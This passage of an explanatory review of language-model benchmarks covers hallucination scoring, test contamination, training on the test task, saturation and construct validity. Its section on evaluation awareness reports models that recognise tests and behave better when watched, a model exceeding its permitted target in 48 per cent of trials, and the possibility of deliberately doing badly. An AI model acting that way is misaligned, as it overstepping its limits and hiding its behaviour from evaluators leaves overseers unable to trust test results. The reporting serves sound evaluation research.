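A model can also give a false answer when it has the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built the TrapQA benchmark to measure how often this happens. Each of its 2,925 main questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, if the description fits both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, adding that the physicist did not formulate special relativity leaves only Fermi. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately, to check whether the model knew them.

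Error rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2 per cent for a version of DeepSeek without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, got 23.9 per cent wrong, and in 61 per cent of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across all the models, both separate answers were wrong in at most 5.5 per cent of errors. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, no model got more than 3.4 per cent wrong.

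Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these errors. Hu and colleagues propose that common associations from pretraining override the deciding fact, much like the shortcuts in inference tests and the preference for likely answers in cipher tests. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the better known of the two, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. The researchers suggest that more specific associations are responsible, such as one between a person and an award, but they couldn't measure how often these appear in the models' training data.

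TrapQA doesn't refute the explanation of hallucination by rare facts or by the incentive to guess. Hu and colleagues' study excludes invented answers caused by missing knowledge, as well as failures to abstain, and its scoring counts a refusal to choose as an error. Kalai and colleagues could also attribute the TrapQA errors to a poor model, a category broad enough to fit almost any mistake. That breadth protects their theory from refutation, but it also means the theory did not predict which questions would be hard.

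### What a penalty leaves out

A threshold rule looks only at the answer a model gives. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that it ignores how the model divides its uncertainty. Suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 40 per cent. One gives 59 per cent to wrong options and 1 per cent to "I don't know", while the other gives 21 per cent to wrong options and 39 per cent to "I don't know". Burns proposes the score

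(*p*(right) − *p*(wrong)) × (1 − *p*(I don't know))

which gives the first model −0.19 and the second 0.12. On half of the 12 benchmarks Burns rescored this way, all six models tested had negative scores.

The new score describes a model in more detail, but it creates much the same incentive as a penalty of 1. To maximise its expected score, a model should put all its probability on its best answer if that answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and otherwise all of it on "I don't know". Calculating the new score also requires access to the model's probabilities, whereas applying a penalty requires only the answer.

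Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all wrong answers as equally bad and does not account for hedged replies such as "I would guess". They add that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a model that follows stated thresholds might still misjudge the risk in ordinary use.

### AA-Omniscience

Within months of the first paper, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a benchmark based on the same argument. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search the web. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty. The main metric is

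index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

It runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 0.5.

Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 on its high setting was more accurate than Claude (39 per cent against 36), but it gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, so its index was about −10. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this result as a flaw in the metric and suggest a smaller penalty for wrong answers. By the reasoning behind the penalty, though, the result is a finding about the models, because 33 of them would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

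Scores have risen a great deal since. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 33. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent.

Better abstention explains little of Fable 5.2's lead, which comes mainly from knowing more. The model failed to answer 21 per cent of questions correctly, and in 57 per cent of those cases it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, which implies wrong answers to about 12 per cent of all questions. On the original questions, Claude 4.1 Opus gave a wrong answer in 48 per cent of such cases.

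Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, but a high rate doesn't always mean reckless guessing. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of every answer and is right 90 per cent of the time. Every answer is worth giving, yet its hallucination rate is 100 per cent because it never abstains. A low rate can also mislead, because a model can reach one by declining most questions. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, but a small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes next at 8 per cent.

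### How far benchmarks have changed

Kalai and colleagues had asked for established benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, because developers give less attention to separate tests of hallucination. Some influential scores now include such a penalty. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. In version 4.0, it dropped three accuracy tests, including MMLU-Pro, and added AA-Omniscience among others, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The *Nature* paper also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score that adds 1 for each right answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one.

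The revision of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, comes closer to changing an existing benchmark. The revised version gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. This discourages fabrication, but it doesn't reward a model for responding that it can't do the task.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, has models state their confidence in each answer and measures how well that confidence matches their accuracy. Its main metric is still accuracy, which doesn't penalise hallucination. The confidence measure doesn't either, because a model that answered every question wrongly with zero confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

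Developers of coding benchmarks have some reason not to penalize failed attempts. Artificial Analysis argued in its launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt at a new software feature can be useful even if it fails. A programmer who can run the tests loses little from a failed attempt, so a suitable penalty might be close to zero. The penalty would need to be higher where nobody checks the code before using it.

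## Tests that models have trained on or can recognise, 2024 to 2026

A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive to guess, but even a benchmark with a good scoring rule becomes less informative as developers use it. Its questions leak into training text, developers prepare models for its kind of task, the best scores bunch together, and models learn to recognise tests. Each of these makes it harder to tell whether a score is due to the ability a theory describes or to something else.

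### GSM1k, a fresh copy of GSM8K

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its questions may well be in the training data of later models. *GSM-Symbolic* looked for signs of memorisation by changing the names and numbers in 100 of them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from language models. They called the new set GSM1k and compared each model's scores on the two sets.

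The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

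The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models did worse on the new problems, as did the Yi and Gemma families to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve problems they had not memorised. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

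Developers of the leading models may have filtered their training data better, or the models may have learned enough arithmetic that leaked answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

To check whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned the text higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned it relatively low probability. The Llemma models' training data included a few of the test questions, yet their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained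 on similar problems, or had picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that further training on fresh text weakens the effect of a leaked answer, and that long solutions are exponentially harder to memorise than short ones. Multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter, are therefore more vulnerable to leaks than tests that require a full solution.

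Developers can search training data for overlap with tests before they train a model. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including those from GSM8K, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a search covers only the new training data, and the underlying pretrained model may already have trained on the test items.

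Contamination can also produce false evidence for a theory about how models behave. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes classic psychology experiments repeated on language models. A Llama model seemed to show a conformity effect (a tendency to go along with a group) of 46 per cent. The effect fell to 4 per cent when the researchers kept the structure of the experiment but replaced its familiar content, so the model had apparently been reproducing a well-known result.

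### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Many of the hidden tests required details that the problem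 never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent, so the best models were already close to the highest score we could expect from programming skill alone.

The flaws also exposed contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that its description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions.

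OpenAI gives examples of this recall but doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so we can't tell from its account how many points came from memory. Still, a gain of a few points could reflect either better programming or better recall of unstated requirements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

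OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI also favours tasks that experts write privately and people grade, though these are expensive.

### Giving every model the same preparation

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without using any of the benchmark's questions, by training the model on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Some developers mix question-and-answer text into pretraining, and others choose their training text by comparing the benchmark scores that different mixtures produce. But models that have had different amounts of this training are hard to compare.

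The researchers tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its training compute, they fitted the formula

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

where *r* is the accuracy from guessing, *C* is the training compute, and *c* is the point on the log-compute scale at which scores begin to rise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

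They then gave every model the same further training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. This helped the older models more, and the newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from chance.

As a check, they recreated the gap by training only some of the older models on these examples. Those models then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the other older models. The gap disappeared when all the older models received the same training.

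Memorised questions could not easily explain newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and a set of school science questions, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored each answer by its probability as a continuation of the question. When they presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 or 12 points. When they scored MMLU answers as continuations instead of using multiple choice, the lead there fell to less than a point. At equal compute, the newer models' advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions, and they did not necessarily know more.

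The researchers also compared the best accuracy available at each level of compute before and after November 2023, and found that equal preparation shrank the apparent improvement to about a sixth. Smaller models had still become more useful, since Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, and a small model is much cheaper to run.

The extra training also affected emergence. Older models' MMLU scores had begun to rise above guessing at about 10²² training operations, but after 64,000 practice examples they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a twentieth of the compute. The *R*² of a straight-line fit between scores and the logarithm of compute rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Switching to the Brier score, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had suggested, did not remove the jump on MMLU. The smaller models had scored poorly partly because they were unfamiliar with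 the format, and familiarity with the format was also the main difference between the two clusters of Qwen2.5 runs.

This remedy measures how well a model does after practice, but someone who wants to use a model as released may care about the unadjusted score. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and enough practice material, so outsiders can't readily apply it to the leading closed models.

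### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Contamination and practice both push scores up until the best models are hard to tell apart, a state called saturation. So does real progress. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks, using the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best. They divided this gap by its standard error to get a ratio *R*, then calculated

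saturation = exp(−*R*²)

The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. If the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best 88, for example, the gap is 4 percentage points. The standard error is calculated as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of items, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate.

| Items in the benchmark | *R* | Saturation |
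|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

Akhtar and colleagues counted values of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. That count depends on their use of the square root of the number of items. With 10,000 items, an ordinary standard error would make the same 4-point gap a very clear difference, more than nine times the uncertainty. When they used the full number of items instead, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same category out of five.

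Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. The link with size follows partly from the formula, as the table shows. The link with age is more informative but modest. Saturation affected 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent of those older than five years, and this simple trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

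Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Privacy also can't stop models from getting better at the task, and a valid benchmark that saturates for that reason has worked as intended.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argues on its podcast that people can still build harder tests if they are willing to pay for them. He cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Experts checked one another's questions, and by his estimate the benchmark lasted about two years, through the arrival of reasoning models. He also argues that whenever somebody wants an AI system to do a task and it can't, that task could be used for a benchmark.

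His colleague Tom Adamczewski described how hard it is to make a benchmark difficult enough. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation without seeing the source code, though it can run the original to compare outputs. The programs can range from a few lines to some of the largest ever written, yet models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Burnham considers even that result useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement.

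Harder benchmarks are a good answer to the worry that measurement will become impossible. They are less useful for testing a theory over several years, because a harder benchmark usually measures something slightly different. To connect old and new results, researchers have to test some models on both benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index requires.

### Models that know they are being tested

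Theories about a model's values or habits are also harder to test when the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness as significant and said the model did not always put its awareness into words, so evaluators cannot detect every case by reading what the model writes.

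Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness in the internal activity of a later model, Mythos 5.2, during simulated situations. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

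Without that estimate, nobody can infer from test results how a model behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of difficult situations when it doesn't suspect a test, but in only 1 per cent when it does. If it recognises half of all tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 5.5 per cent of them. If the next version recognises 90 per cent, they will see 1.9 per cent, and the model will appear much safer even though it still misbehaves in close to 10 per cent of difficult situations in ordinary use. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this error. The error could also go the other way, if a model misbehaves more in situations it believes are fictional.

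In September 2026, OpenAI reported testing whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better at respecting limits, at recognising such tests, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

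A model's awareness that it is being tested does not always invalidate the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the test environment. An unusual, high-stakes request might make a model suspicious wherever it occurs, so the test would still be representative if the model would meet the same requests in real use. Signs of an artificial environment are more damaging because they occur only in tests. To tell the two apart, the institute collected records of models doing real work and compared how often awareness appeared there and in its tests.

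Whether a model can recognise a test matters less when the test measures ability, because the model can't solve a problem just by recognising that it comes from an exam. It could still do badly on purpose.

### What a thermometer doesn't do to water

Language models change between rounds of testing, partly because developers choose training text and methods by their effect on benchmark scores. Regnault did not face this problem, because he could heat his thermometers to the same temperature repeatedly, and measuring air did not change how it expanded. Some scholars argue that benchmarks even redefine the capabilities they are supposed to measure.

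In Chang's epistemic iteration, a better instrument corrects earlier beliefs about the same quantity. When results from a new language model contradict an earlier result, the old theory may have been wrong, or it may have been right about older models only. McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 did much worse on rare tasks than on common ones was correct, although most of that gap had disappeared in o1.

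Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare. Preparing models equally makes them comparable at one moment, but it doesn't show which earlier findings still apply.

How well an old result predicts a new model's behaviour depends on whether the new model shares the cause of that result. The limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass comes from its architecture, so training on a benchmark cannot remove it, provided the unproved assumption behind the limit is right. The reversal curse should persist in models with ordinary next-token training, except for facts they have read in both orders. BERT's failures on HANS came largely from the examples in MNLI, so there is no reason to expect them in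 a model that never trained on those examples. The amount of compute at which MMLU scores start to rise is an even poorer guide to new models, because training on 64,000 practice questions changed it twentyfold.

Findings about how models behave in tests are harder to carry over from one model to the next, because the cause of the behaviour is often unknown. If a new model passes a test that its predecessor failed, researchers need to know how often each model recognised the test and how much that affected its behaviour.

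## The dispute over what benchmark scores can show, 2021 to 2026

Researchers disagree about what a benchmark score shows, even when no answers have leaked and the model doesn't recognise the test. Some think scores can't support a claim about an ability unless a theory of that ability guided the choice of tasks. Others point out that machine learning made rapid progress with benchmarks built without such a theory.

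### Choosing tasks without a theory

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected to benchmarks that supposedly measure general abilities, such as language understanding. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum of everything in the world, where a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argued that any dataset is likewise a limited collection that somebody chose, and that adding more to it would not solve the problem.

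Early benchmarks had narrower aims. In the 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored competitions on practical tasks such as speech recognition. One can judge such a benchmark simply by whether it resembles the job the system will do. GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI, was instead supposed to measure general language understanding. Its creators gathered 30 suggestions in an informal survey of colleagues and chose among them mainly on practical grounds, such as licences, data formats and whether models still had room to improve. They left out pragmatics, the study of how context affects what a speaker means. GLUE also tested knowledge of English together with knowledge of the world, which is far more open-ended.

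Raji and colleagues accepted benchmarks for well-defined tasks but objected to claims like Microsoft's in January 2021 that beating the human score on GLUE's successor was "an important milestone toward general AI". To study broader abilities, they recommended analysing errors, removing parts of a system to see what each contributes, and writing test items systematically. HANS takes this last approach, with separate items for each of three suspected shortcuts.

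Bean and colleagues, including Raji, later examined how well benchmark designers justify their tests. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

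| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give a contested definition (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| Take all items from data that were readily available | 12.3% |
| Present some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |

Going by the first two rows, only about 41 per cent of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. The choice of questions can also limit what a score shows. The AIME mathematics competition forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on a benchmark that reuses these problems is poor evidence of how a model handles larger numbers.

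The percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review's standard for evidence of validity was also low, and a designer's suggestion that a benchmark better captured users' intentions could meet it. The review did not test whether benchmarks with clear definitions predict models' behaviour better than others, so it can't show how much a missing definition matters.

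### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what it would take to show that a new benchmark measures an ability such as reasoning. Freiesleben (2026) compared three of their answers in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity is the most demanding. It requires that reasoning be a real property of the model and that differences in this property cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can show this yet. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition, but none that corresponds to reasoning as a whole.

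Under the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed and Michael Kane refined, validity belongs to the conclusion that somebody draws from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

The measured performance of a set of models, together with some assumptions, has to imply the conclusion. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on GSM8K. To conclude that it would get about 90 per cent of similar new problems right, a researcher has to assume that the test is a large enough and representative sample and that the model didn't train on it. To conclude that the model is good at mathematical reasoning, the researcher also has to assume that grade-school word problems represent such reasoning. Under this account, researchers state the conclusion, list the assumptions, look for evidence for and against each, and then narrow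 the conclusion to fit the evidence. Freiesleben objects that this procedure offers little help in working out what reasoning is, so it is hard to know which tasks would represent it.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 nomological account defines a construct by its place in a network of relations. On this account, reasoning is the ability that people use to continue number sequences and solve logical puzzles, that tends to accompany good working memory, and that has little to do with emotional intelligence. A test of reasoning is valid if its scores show these relations. Freiesleben prefers this account because it gives reasoning a definite meaning without requiring anyone to find it inside a model.

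### Borrowing a map of human abilities

To show how this would work, Freiesleben uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely supported account of human abilities. The theory has three levels: narrow tasks, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory, and a general factor that explains why the capabilities correlate.

A developer would start by building a benchmark for each narrow task. One item might be to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 (the answer is 21). If two groups independently build benchmarks for this task, models' scores on the two should correlate strongly. The developer would then combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning and check it against other benchmarks. Across many models, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores.

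The theory describes people, and models' abilities may be organised differently. Freiesleben acknowledges this, but argues that people who hear that a model can reason will expect of it what they expect of a person who reasons well. Starting from the human network keeps the technical meaning of "reason" close to the ordinary one, and researchers can revise the network if models don't fit it.

Researchers who apply a theory of human cognition to language models may find it hard to tell when the theory needs revision. Some studies suggest that models do very well on reasoning but badly on working memory, which the theory would not predict. Either the benchmarks are poor or the theory is wrong about models, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have only begun to adopt the standards of psychological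 testing.

Borsboom has a more basic objection, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Scores on a supposed reasoning benchmark could correlate with working memory scores, as predicted, merely because of the effect of model size that Kearns identified. Freiesleben replies that a real underlying ability would produce systematic correlations, so finding the expected pattern is at least necessary for showing that a benchmark measures one.

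Researchers can sometimes meet Borsboom's standard for narrower abilities. When Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas changed the taxi model's internal representation of its position, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new position. This is direct evidence that the representation causes the behaviour, which correlations between scores could not provide.

### Rankings instead of scores

Machine learning advanced for decades without nomological networks. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes this point in an essay introducing his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test data locked away, because a test becomes less reliable once people use it to choose between models. Instead, they put the tests online and competed for years to improve their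 scores. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though, in theory, they shouldn't have.

Hardt argues that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, which often holds on other data even when the scores don't. As evidence, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* cites a 2019 study of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues collected new test images by the original procedure and found that models' accuracy fell but their order stayed nearly the same.

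In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a much larger change. They used noisy web data to build a dataset as big as ImageNet but drastically different in other respects. The main architectures developed for ImageNet, when trained and tested on the new dataset, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Their improvements over earlier architectures were also strongly correlated between the two datasets.

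Raji and colleagues had criticised ImageNet, among other benchmarks. Its categories came from an English word database and ranged from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", and nearly half of its images came from the United States. The ImageNot result suggests that these arbitrary choices had little effect on which architecture performed best. It doesn't show that a high ImageNet score measures visual understanding in general, the claim Raji and colleagues disputed.

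### Why language models are harder to rank

Salaudeen and Hardt could train every architecture on the same images, but language models have had different amounts of training for the task being tested, so a weaker model may outrank a stronger one. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) examined this problem with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. As released, the models ranked in conflicting orders, even on benchmarks meant to test similar skills. After every model received the same training for each benchmark, the rankings agreed much better. Multiplying one number for each model by one number for each benchmark then came close to reproducing all the scores.

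Combining tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty. On a benchmark that ranks models by their average position on three tasks, model A might come first on the first two tasks and second on the third, while model B comes second on the first two and first on the third. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weaker models are added that come third and fourth on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.67, so B leads although neither model has changed. Hardt notes that adding weak models can change the order at the top of popular benchmarks in this way, and that benchmarks with more varied tasks are more vulnerable.

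A third difficulty is that models may become better than the people who grade them. Developers can use other models as judges, but these models tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias using a small set of answers that people have checked. But if the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of checked answers.

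Rankings are also of limited use for testing a theory. McCoy and colleagues predicted that GPT-4 would decode common ciphers better than rare ones. No ranking of models on either task could confirm this, because the prediction compares tasks for a single model. Rankings can also hide a weakness that all the models share. *CogGym* (2026) compared models' judgements with people's in psychology experiments. For 15 experiments that researchers had repeated with new participants, the average *R*² with the original human judgements was 0.84 for the new participants and 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' order was more stable than their level of agreement with people, but the order alone would not show how far all of them fell short.

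### Tests written for people

Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a teacher can detect the misunderstanding with a few questions.

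In their formal version, an interpretation *f* of a concept assigns 1 to every definition or example it accepts and 0 to every one it rejects. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of questions for which

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers all of these questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. The same inference works for language models if *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations they might have, equals *F*ₕ. But a model could answer them all correctly while misunderstanding the concept in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

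An exam can detect a model's misunderstandings even if they differ from people's, as long as they always cause a mistake on a keystone question. The argument therefore does not require models and people to misunderstand a concept in the same ways. To invalidate an exam, one has to show not only that models differ from people but also that some models pass it and then misuse the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They also tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could recognise examples of it, write new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce the rhymes.

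The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing. The first rate is scaled so that random guessing would score 1, so 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers on about 28 per cent of questions. The other two are ordinary error rates.

Each model also wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to MMLU questions they had got right, then graded correct and deliberately flawed answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test, giving unexpected grades 33 per cent of the time against 23. The results therefore don't establish that reasoning training gives models a more consistent understanding of concepts.

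### Objections to the experiment

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding, its performance on further questions improved only modestly. But they did not test people who had defined the concepts correctly on the same tasks. They relied on examples of mistakes that they thought a person who understood the concept would not make. The reply's guess is that people would still fail less often than the models did.

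A model may also fail to apply a concept for reasons other than misunderstanding it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares such cases to a nervous student who does badly on an exam despite knowing the material. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a pretrained model may be unable to answer a false-belief question in the required format yet give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that it is unfair to demand near-perfect scores from models while excusing people's mistakes as slips.

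A later paper, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), more directly measures the difference between knowing a character's mental state and using that knowledge. It takes a model's accuracy on questions that ask what the mental state is and subtracts its accuracy on questions that require using it, for instance to predict behaviour. It also reports both accuracies, because a gap of zero could mean that the model is equally good or equally bad at both. Using a belief also takes common sense, so people might show a gap too.

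The experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues is good evidence that these seven models often couldn't use concepts they could define. A benchmark made up mostly of definitions would have overestimated their abilities. The experiment is weaker evidence that the models misunderstood concepts in ways no person does, because it has no human results.

### Scores that redefine an ability

A benchmark may also change what researchers mean by the ability it tests. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that every benchmark contains assumptions about an ability, that developers build systems to do well under those assumptions, and that the field eventually equates the ability with whatever raises the score. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its target once people try to improve the measure. In the case Kalaitzidis describes, the target changes along with the measure, so researchers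 no longer notice a gap between them.

He proposes an audit with four steps, and applies it to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that learn autonomously:

1. State the claimed ability. Here it is learning from the real world without people managing the training.
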